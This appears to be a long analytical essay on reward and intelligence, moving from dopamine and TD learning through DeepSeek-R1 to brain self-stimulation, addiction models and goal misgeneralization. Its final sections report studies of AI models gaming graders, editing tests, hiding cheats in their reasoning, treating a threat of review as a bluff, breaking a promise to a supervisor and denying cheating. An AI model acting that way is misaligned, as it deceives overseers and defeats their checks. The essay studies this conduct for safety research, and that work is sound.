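The dopamine finding gives almost no support to Silver and colleagues' thesis that reward is enough to produce intelligence, because the brain contains much besides dopamine neurons, including a cortex that seems to learn without reward.

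As for necessity, a single example of an intelligent system shows only one way to build one. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls for closer ties between neuroscience and AI. Engineers like to say that nobody studies birds to build better planes, but the paper replies that aviation pioneers did, and that many AI researchers are aiming for human-level intelligence, whereas aircraft designers aren't aiming for bird-level flight. That is a good reason to study brains, but it doesn't show that a machine must copy any particular part of one.

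### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how far the finding could move someone towards believing in necessity:

new odds = old odds × P(match if necessary) / P(match if not necessary)

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose someone starts with even odds that TD-like learning is necessary for general intelligence. If it is, human brains must have it, but experimenters might fail to find it, so the probability of finding it is 0.6. If it isn't, evolution might have produced it anyway because it helps animals find food, so the probability of finding it is 0.3. Finding it then moves the odds that it is necessary from even to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 per cent.

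Even odds are a generous starting point for a claim about every possible general intelligence. For someone who starts at odds of 1 to 9, or 10 per cent, the finding doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that engineers and neuroscientists arrived at TD learning independently. Barto (2019) makes the best case for this in *Reinforcement Learning*. He calls the match with dopamine an "unplanned correspondence" and connects TD learning with two ideas from the 1950s that had nothing to do with the brain. Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted its score for a position toward its score for later positions. Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, a method for planning a sequence of decisions, works out the last decisions first and uses them to choose the earlier ones.

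But studies of animal behaviour also inspired TD learning, and an algorithm that predicts how animals respond to signals of food is already more likely than most to resemble the neurons involved.

This influence was probably loose. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. The history of TD learning fits this. Sutton and Barto published models of conditioning in 1981 and 1990, based on largely the same experiments. Only the 1990 model used the TD algorithm, whose logic they had worked out in between while trying to build machines that learn. If the animal data alone had been enough to suggest the algorithm, they might have found it by 1981.

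To include the shared history in the example, let d be the probability that TD learning drew enough on studies of behaviour to make a match likely whether or not TD-like learning is necessary. If it did, the probability of a match is 0.8 either way. Otherwise, the original figures apply.

| d | P(match if necessary) | P(match if not) | New odds | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 to 1 | 67% |
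| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.27 to 1 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |

At d = 0.5, most of the support is gone. This correction should weaken the support from distributional RL less, because engineers developed the method before it was compared with brain data. But few people would call this refinement of TD learning necessary for general intelligence.

### Flies learn from dopamine too

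The 0.3 in the example may also be too low, because much simpler animals learn using dopamine. In fruit flies, a subset of dopamine neurons carries the reinforcing effect of sugar, according to *Presynaptic inhibition of dopamine neurons controls optimistic bias*. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* notes that dopamine influences learning in both vertebrates and invertebrates. If flies have dopamine-driven reinforcement, its presence in people can't by itself explain human-level intelligence. Its presence in flies also suggests that evolution would have given our ancestors something similar whether or not general intelligence required it.

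It is less clear that insects compute prediction errors. In 2017, *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning* pointed out that nobody had established what signal dopamine neurons carry in any insect. In crickets and honeybees, dopamine seems to convey punishment, while a different chemical, octopamine, seems to convey reward.

Later work makes it more likely that flies compute prediction errors. Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), in *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, modelled the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain that learns which smells lead to good or bad outcomes. In their model, dopamine neurons receive predictions from the mushroom body's output neurons and signal the difference between prediction and outcome. The model reproduced the results of a broad range of conditioning experiments. *Reward expectations direct learning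 and drive operant matching in Drosophila* (2023) reported that flies calculate an expected reward when they divide their choices between options. Their brains have many feedback connections that could support this calculation, but the mechanism is still unclear.

Finding that flies use something simpler than a TD error wouldn't help the dopamine argument much, because the best evidence for TD errors in mammals comes largely from mice and rats, which are also far from human-level intelligence.

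A better reply is that two animals can share a component that works on a very different scale and with very different representations. In an example from Barto's history, Samuel's checkers program and TD-Gammon both learned by moving earlier predictions towards later ones. Samuel's program scored positions with a fairly simple formula, and it learned to beat Samuel but not expert players. TD-Gammon used a multilayer neural network, played more than a million games against itself, and became nearly as good as the world's strongest players. The games differ too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows how much the same kind of error can achieve with a better network.

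The reply shows that TD learning could still be part of human intelligence. But if scale and representations account for the difference between a fly and a person, they are what an engineer most needs to get right, and the dopamine finding gives little guidance on either.

### The bitter lesson

In his well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the inventors of TD learning, warns that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". Drawing on 70 years of AI research, he argues that building human knowledge into a machine helps at first but eventually loses to general methods with more computing power. In 1997, a program using massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs built on knowledge of words and the human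 vocal tract.

Sutton's objection to programming in the contents of minds, such as people's ways of thinking about space or objects, doesn't rule out learning from brains. He recommends building in only general methods that can discover such things, and TD learning is a general method. He gives learned value functions some of the credit for progress in Go. He would have more reason to object to copying the innate structure that Zador emphasizes, because it includes solutions evolution has already found.

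"The Bitter Lesson" and the appeal to brains differ on what counts as evidence. Sutton judges a method by whether it keeps improving as computing power grows, and if a method failed this test, finding it in the brain would not help its case. Hassabis and colleagues also think that what ultimately matters to an engineer is whether a method works. But they would let a finding about the brain justify more work on an algorithm that still performs poorly, and "The Bitter Lesson" offers no reason to do that.

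Sutton's essay ends by calling for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Developers of language models have since combined the two approaches by first training models to predict human text and then using RL to improve them.

### RL on top of prediction

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an unusually clear test of what the second stage adds. DeepSeek took a base model that had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens and trained it by RL, without first training it on worked solutions. The result was called R1-Zero. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a required format. During training, the model's average score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It also began to write longer solutions, check its work and try alternative approaches.

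The proportions of pretraining and reinforcement learning resemble those in LeCun's cake analogy. The RL run had 10,400 steps, each with 512 graded answers, for a total of about 5.3 million grades. The base model had already trained on about 2.8 million tokens for each of those grades.

So few grades could achieve so much partly because the base model already got some answers right. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm, called GRPO, gave each answer a score, A, by comparing its reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

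A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 81 per cent for a model that succeeds once in 10 attempts, but 0.0016 per cent for one that succeeds once in a million.

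DeepSeek similarly explains that the base model could already generate plausible solutions for RL to reinforce, because its training text included a lot of mathematics and code. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Its reward didn't correct these faults, so DeepSeek added supervised examples and other rewards to produce R1.

### New abilities or better selection?

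If RL chooses among solutions that a model can already produce, it may not add any abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

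1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Two made-up problems show how RL could improve a model's first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all.

| Model | Problem A, chance per attempt | Problem B, chance per attempt | Average solved in 1 attempt | Average solved in 128 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

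Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had reached the answer by sound reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model on 23 of 25. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

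This is good evidence that RL, as developers applied it to these models, mostly made existing solutions more likely, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's base model, and much more capable models have appeared since. Yue and colleagues call for better exploration, more training and tasks with many rounds of interaction.

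The distinction between selecting and adding also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. If a proof has 50 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 95 per cent per step, the model will complete it about once in 13 attempts. The trained model can then produce a proof that the base model practically never would, even though the base model could already produce each step.

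Later researchers continued the dispute. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) considers the stages of training together. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers yes to Yue and colleagues' question and repeats their phrase "beyond the base model". A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, often from easy to hard. This could overcome the weakness in the GRPO example, because a model that gets no reward on a hard problem might first learn from easier ones until it begins to succeed.

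### What the brain still adds

DeepSeek's result is much better evidence about whether RL is useful in machines than a recording from a monkey. It also counts somewhat against the idea that TD learning is necessary. GRPO uses a kind of reward prediction error, with the group's average as the prediction, but it has no learned value function and never compares one prediction with the next. DeepSeek avoided a value model partly because it would have taken a lot of memory and computing power. R1 can't refute the idea that TD learning is necessary, because it isn't a general intelligence, but it shows that a machine can learn a good deal of mathematical reasoning without TD errors.

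The dopamine finding still gives engineers a reason to keep working on value functions. If brains compute temporal-difference (TD) errors, the extra machinery for predicting value was probably worth having for animals. A value function could also address Karpathy's complaint that training credits every step of a successful answer, a complaint that applies to GRPO too.

A learned prediction of reward may have been useful to brains for a reason that doesn't apply to language models. DeepSeek could have its model answer the same question 16 times and use the average score as the prediction. A monkey can't repeat the same moment, so it needs another way to judge whether an outcome was better than expected. An agent that learned from one continuous stream of experience, as Silver and Sutton propose, would have the same limitation.

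## Whether people and animals pursue their own reward signal

Drugs and electrodes can trigger reward in a brain without the food, company or success that normally brings it. They resemble the button in Turner's argument that reward needn't become a learner's aim. They also let people and animals take control of their own reward signal, as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect a capable agent to do. Some animals and a few patients have pressed such a button thousands of times, which supporters of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne can cite as evidence. Turner's supporters can cite the fact that most people never look for one.

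### A pedal under the window

The psychologist James Olds discovered the effect while giving a rat quarter-second pulses of current through an electrode in its brain as it wandered around an open space. The rat kept going back to where it had received the last pulse, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) then reported a more controlled experiment, in which rats kept pressing a lever that gave them only a brief pulse. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the pulses reinforced pressing about as well as natural rewards do.

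Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, shows how much the rate depended on where the tip of the electrode lay.

| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Any, with no rewarding current, after the first hour | About 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just ahead of the hypothalamus | About 3,000 |
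| Back of the hypothalamus | About 5,000 |
| Midbrain, near the interpeduncular nucleus | Up to 7,000 |

Rats stimulated themselves at the highest rates when the electrode was close to the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie. But the current activated cells of every kind up to at least half a millimetre away, so these experiments can't show that dopamine alone was responsible. When Olds placed 76 electrodes roughly at random, rats sought stimulation at only 36 of the points and avoided it at 11.

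One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward, in the septal area, did seem to get enough. One of them pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or the whole day. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* adds an unpublished story in which macaques wouldn't let go of the control, and a mechanic at the air-force base where they lived had to pull it away with a motor built for retracting landing gear.

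Olds also compared stimulation with food. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified floor to reach the next pulse of stimulation, and they tolerated far more pain for it than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did for food. The rats ran for one reward at a time, so the experiment didn't test which reward they would choose. The 1997 dopamine article does mention rats that often preferred stimulation when offered both.

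How the rats found the pedal matters more to the alignment dispute than how hard they pressed it. Olds had put it where a rat would step on it when looking out of the only opening in the box, and rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour even when it gave no rewarding current. They could therefore find it without suspecting that a pedal might control their reward. Turner's account predicts the same outcome, since his tidying robot also becomes a button-presser after one accidental press.

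A maze experiment comes closer to showing that the rats had stimulation as a goal. Their first run to the pedal each day took over 100 seconds on average, then about 50, 30 and 12 on successive days. They had not yet received any stimulation on those days, so they must have remembered where to go. But a policy strengthened by earlier stimulation would produce the same times, whether or not the rats expected stimulation at the pedal.

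### Patients with electrodes

The human evidence comes from a few patients, several of them treated by the psychiatrist Robert Heath in New Orleans. BBC's *The science of addiction* describes Patient B-19, a man with a drug problem whom Heath tried to "cure" of homosexuality in 1970. When B-19 could switch on the electrodes in his brain himself, he did so more than 1,000 times a session and became intensely aroused. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* recounts an earlier experiment by Heath's group, in which a 35-year-old man had electrodes in eight brain structures and the researchers kept changing which ones his lever and button controlled.

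People who frequently press a button to stimulate their own brains don't necessarily enjoy it. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath concluded from two patients that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, notes that the sites people found most reinforcing weren't always the most pleasant. Heath also stimulated the septal region in 54 patients and reported varying degrees of sexual arousal but never orgasm. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, researchers still disagree about whether such stimulation gave pleasure or only a craving for more.

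The clearest case of compulsion is a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) presents her as proof that people can become addicted to brain stimulation. At her worst, she used the device all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current, according to the case report, as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She sometimes begged for someone to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

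Both sides can use that last detail. She pursued the signal despite great harm to herself, but she also objected to doing so because of other things she cared about. Her case and Heath's are weak evidence about people in general, though. The patients were ill before they got their electrodes, and doctors handed them the controls. Doctors also publish reports about patients who can't stop turning the dial but have little reason to report on those who leave it alone.

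### A drug that learning cannot cancel

Addiction offers far more cases and also allows a test of the TD account. In ordinary TD learning, the error at a reward disappears once the learner expects that reward. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, however well the user predicts the dose. If dopamine carries the error, the error from these drugs never reaches zero, and the TD account can be tested against how users learn.

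Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, answers with a small change to the equation. For a state that lasts one time step, it is

δ = max{γ[r + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D}

Here D is the extra dopamine the drug produces when the learner enters state s′. When D is 0 and the reward is no worse than expected, this is the ordinary TD error, except that it also discounts the reward by one step. With a drug, the error can never fall below D, whatever the learner has come to expect.

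Suppose food and a drug each give a reward of 1, and no further reward follows either one. D is 0.2 for the drug, γ is 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The table shows the predicted value of the state just before the food and of the state just before the drug.

| Times received | Value before food | Error when the drug arrives | Value before the drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
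| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 10.75 |

The floor on the error causes the runaway growth. If the drug added 0.2 to the ordinary error, the value would settle at 1.2 and the drug would act like a slightly bigger meal. With the floor, every dose adds another 0.1. In Redish's simulations, a learner choosing between a drug and another reward chose the drug more often with experience, and eventually passed up larger rewards for it. Redish didn't believe the value grows forever, because the brain adjusts to repeated doses. When he made each dose weaken the effect of dopamine by 1 per cent, the values stayed finite and the other results were similar.

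The model predicts that blocking should not occur with cocaine. If cue A already predicts cocaine and the experimenter then presents A and B together, the error should still be at least D, so the animal should learn about B. Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that rats showed blocking with cocaine, as they do with food.

A 2010 experiment by Marks and colleagues also went against Redish's model. They trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, because even a small dose produces a positive error, but the rats didn't behave as if it had.

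Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argue that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine keeps dopamine from being cleared away but reduces the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases their bursts. They trained rats with food or nicotine, then measured what share of the rats' lever presses went to a lever that switched on the second cue, with 0.5 meaning no preference.

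With food, the share was 0.59 in rats that should have shown blocking and 0.69 in the others, which is the normal effect. With nicotine, the shares were 0.57 and 0.55. Jaffe and colleagues conclude from the similar shares that nicotine escapes blocking. But neither nicotine group pressed significantly more than chance by their own criterion, so the rats may have learned little about the second cue in either condition, in which case there was no learning to block. The seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue did press for the second, at 0.74. In a 2021 chapter, Redish describes this subgroup's result as exactly what his model predicted, but seven rats selected for their high response rates are weak evidence for the model.

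The model's predictions about the timing of dopamine were more accurate. It predicts two bursts in an experienced animal, one at the cue and one at the drug, and researchers have recorded both in rats trained with cocaine. In later recordings, however, the two bursts occurred in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, whereas the model has a single signal.

TD theorists can also revise the model so that it predicts blocking for cocaine. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) does this by supposing that long-term drug use raises the baseline against which the brain measures reward. Panlilio and colleagues therefore refuted only the claim that cocaine produces a prediction error that learning can't cancel, not TD learning itself. But because one version of TD learning predicts blocking and another predicts its absence, neither result gives the theory much support.

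Redish has since come to see addiction as a symptom with many possible causes, one of which might be a runaway dopamine signal. Others involve planning, as when a teenager smokes because they wrongly believe it looks attractive. An addict who robs a shop for drug money is also planning, not just repeating a habit that the drug has reinforced.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge's separation of wanting from liking began with rats that had almost no dopamine and still licked their lips at sugar. The licking did not seem to be a fixed reflex, which would reveal nothing about pleasure, because such rats' reactions could change in both directions without dopamine. They began to gape at a sweet taste after researchers taught them an aversion to it, and a drug that acts on chemicals other than dopamine made them lick more at a different sweet taste.

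Robinson and Berridge recount that stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food but didn't make them lick their lips more, which is a sign of pleasure. Drugs that act on the brain's opioid receptors do alter such expressions of pleasure.

Robinson and Berridge explain addiction by adding a third finding. In vulnerable individuals, repeated doses with breaks between them make the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug, and this change can last for months or years after the last dose. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or fades. In Redish's 2004 model, desire grows through learning alone. The two theories disagree about the cause, but in both a person can end up pursuing a drug far more than its pleasure would explain.

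Not everyone accepts such a deep division between wanting and liking. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents Rolls's theory, in which the genome specifies a goal once, and this makes an animal both work for the goal and feel good on getting it. A single specification would be simpler to evolve than two. The theory explains well why wanting and liking usually go together, but a drug that was absent during the animal's evolution could still produce one without the other.

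The separation matters to the alignment dispute because "pursuing reward" can mean several things. A person might pursue juice, the taste of juice, or the brain signal that juice triggers. The cocaine users who kept pressing for a dose they believed was a placebo were not knowingly pursuing any of these. Opioid users in a similar study worked for a dose of morphine they couldn't feel, but not for a real placebo. The signal drove their behaviour although they didn't value, or even notice, an experience it brought. This is very different from the behaviour of Cohen's agent, which works out where its reward comes from and plans to control it. It doesn't support Turner's view either, because the signal changed people's behaviour independently of their values.

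### Why most people don't take heroin

Turner's side argues that most people avoid heroin because other rewards have taught them to care about their families and work, and they foresee that heroin would make them care less. The rival explanation is that people often do pursue the reward signal when they have easy access to it, and that price, law and scarcity keep everyone else from doing so.

Heroin is a poor test of whether people want reward, because a far-sighted reward maximizer would refuse it too. Suppose an ordinary day gives 1 unit of reward, while taking heroin gives 10 a day for a month and then −1 a day for the rest of the year. The year with heroin totals 300 − 335 = −35, against 365 without it. A fairer test would offer people a harmless device that gives reward on demand. Lukeprog's *Most people say they wouldn't choose the pleasure machine* reports that most people say they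 would refuse such a device. This is weak evidence for Turner's side, because people answering a hypothetical question give up nothing by saying no.

The evidence on drug use doesn't fully fit either explanation. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, but that fewer than 4 per cent of patients who get opioids for pain develop problematic use. Both groups have taken opioids, so exposure alone isn't enough to cause addiction. But the groups also differ in dose, setting and supervision, and people who try heroin have chosen to. Many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties, and it seems unlikely that they all lost their suppliers. But people buy less of a drug when its price rises, as the access explanation predicts.

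Rats are a useful comparison because they presumably can't foresee what addiction would do to them. Researchers often measure how much a rat values a drug by doubling the number of lever presses required for each successive dose until the rat gives up. Rats work harder for cocaine than for sweet water on this test, but when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let rats choose between the two, most chose the sweet water.

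*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* offers a reason for the contradiction. Cocaine is a stimulant, so each dose may make a rat press the lever more, regardless of how much it values the next dose. When the researchers added a ten-minute wait after each reward, long enough for this effect to wear off, the rats worked no harder for cocaine than for sweet water. Most rats with easy access to cocaine therefore prefer something else, and this doesn't require foresight. A minority still choose cocaine and will also cross a floor that shocks them to reach it.

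To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to study people before their first dose, because both predict that some people will want more after it. They could compare hospital staff who handle opioids every day with similar staff who don't, and count how many in each group start using them. If values formed by other rewards are the main thing that keeps people from using opioids, the difference between the groups should be small among people who know the risks and have much to lose, but if limited access is the main thing, the difference should be large even among those people. Both groups would need to have similar levels of stress and pain. A harmless stimulator would be a better test than any drug if researchers could describe it accurately to volunteers and record how many declined to try it.

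Even a clear answer about people and animals might not apply to AI, because a model in training, unlike a person, usually can't decline to experiment. If one in every 10,000 of a model's answers fooled its grader, a run with 5.3 million grades, like DeepSeek's, would reward that trick about 530 times. A model could do the equivalent of refusing to try heroin only if it could recognize such answers and avoid writing them.

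Tampering also works differently from the drug in Redish's model, which adds directly to the prediction error. A program that fools its grader raises the reward, and the error is then calculated as usual. An ordinary TD learner's predictions would rise to match the higher reward and then stop changing. Under GRPO, too, the model learns nothing more from a question once all its answers get the same inflated reward. Cheating could become a firm habit, but its value wouldn't keep climbing as the drug's does.

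Addiction also develops in a brain that keeps learning from every dose. Many AI models stop learning from reward once developers release them, so nothing reinforces any cheating they do after that. If developers notice cheating during training, they can go back to a copy they saved before it began.

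## Whether trained AI systems pursue reward

Researchers can test a trained AI system in ways they can't test a rat or an addict. They can save copies of it at different stages of training, give two copies opposite beliefs about what earns reward, and compare their behavior. The first clear results, however, came from agents far too simple to have such beliefs.

### A coin that moved

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The coin gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the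 end of the level.

The agents picked up some coins on the way. The follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained like this got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Even that small difference might reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than pursuit of the coin.

These results favour Turner's view that reward shapes a learner without becoming its target. Only the coin ever brought reward, but training strengthened running to the right, which had always led to the coin. In a second game, training likewise strengthened collecting keys, which was only a means to reward. Agents got reward for opening chests, which required keys, and they trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all, although half were useless.

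The CoinRun agents didn't pursue their own predictions of reward either. Each agent had a policy and a value function, and the value function's predictions were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through, leaving the spot where its value function was highest. Training had given the policy and the value function different proxies for the same reward.

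Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in it. But nobody can tell whether such an agent pursues coins or reward, because the two always occur together in this game.

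The agents also saw only the pixels on the screen, which contained no information about how a program computes reward. Cohen could accept all the results of these experiments, since his argument concerns agents that form theories about where their reward comes from.

### Three explanations for cheating

Language models could form such theories. Suppose a coding model has learned to edit the file of tests that its program is supposed to pass. It may simply have a habit, with tasks that look like its training tasks triggering the edit. It may have the goal of passing the task as graded, in which case it would drop the trick if it learned that something other than the tests decided the result. Or its goal may be reward itself, the number that training uses to update it. It would then edit the tests only because passing them brings reward, and would ignore them if it found a more direct way to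 raise the number. (In Mallen and colleagues' terms, a kludge could contain the habit, while a reward-seeker has the goal of reward.)

Counting how often models cheat can't establish their motives. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a test by the AI safety company Gray Swan with 25 scenarios that gave agents a chance to fool the scoring or overstep their task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. A model could have a low rate because it wants to do the job properly or because it recognizes the trap.

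At least one recent model seems to cheat less when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that its author describes as quick and very tentative. The experiment added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

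Fable 5.1's steady behaviour is consistent with a habit. Fable 5.2's behaviour depended on what it thought the task measured, which fits a goal of passing the task as graded. However, a model that cared about its users' wishes could also have read the line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. The comparison also covers only one environment.

Asking AI models whether they pursue reward doesn't settle the question. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

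### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators more evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. A habit carried over from training doesn't explain well why they put so much effort into learning about a scorer. Wanting to pass the test explains it better, but so does wanting reward, since an agent that wanted reward would also need to know what earned it.

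Google has seen something similar on a much smaller scale. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

A model's written reasoning is useful as evidence only if training does not shape it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for cheating affected the model's written reasoning. Words connected with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, yet signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before.

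The most detailed study of such reasoning is *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, in which Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during RL training for capabilities, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario. It increased over training, even in tasks where the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same, and the model also began to search its environment for a grader. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

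Successful reward hacking was very rare throughout this stretch of training, so the model can't have learned to focus on grading mainly from successful cheating. Thinking about what hidden tests will check also helps it solve problems honestly, and that may be enough for RL to reinforce such thinking.

Later safety training reduced metagaming in some tasks but hardly at all in others. In a task about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of attempts, and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model came to act well for good reasons or stopped writing down its real reasons. The post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* criticises their interpretation of the transcripts.

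*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler experiment, in which the model has to output a number and a hint in the prompt suggests that a different answer from the one the user asked for will score better. The version of o3 from late in RL training followed the hint more often than either the early version or the released model. The late version sometimes did so even when told that following the hint was unwanted, or that people would review its reasoning if it did. In one case it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff. It could also decode a hint written in a programming language known for being almost unreadable.

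One commenter thought that only a model close to wanting reward for its own sake would behave so openly. The experimenter replied that a model with some other long-term aim might have learned the same behaviour, because going straight for reward had worked well in training. The experimenter concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test whether models care about how they are graded without relying on what the models say about their motives. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, train two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and training manuals. One copy's documents say that the automatic grader favours one coding style and users favour another, while the other copy's documents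 reverse these preferences. Both copies then write code. If each copy uses the style its documents link to the grader, the model gives more weight to the grader's preferences than to the users'.

The preferences need to conflict because when the researchers gave models only one party's preference, the models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that wanted to please users would then have changed its style too. The documents also never describe a model acting on a preference, so the models had no example to imitate.

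The researchers measure the difference between the copies in log-odds:

gap = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is how often a model takes an action when the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't, and p₂ is how often it takes the same action when their preferences are reversed. If p₁ − p₂ is positive, the model favours the grader.

They applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same training run. The gaps grew over training whenever the grader was one of the two parties in conflict, but changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. So the model hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

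Another test involved a more serious choice. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this. The last column applies the formula to the published rates.

| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
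| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
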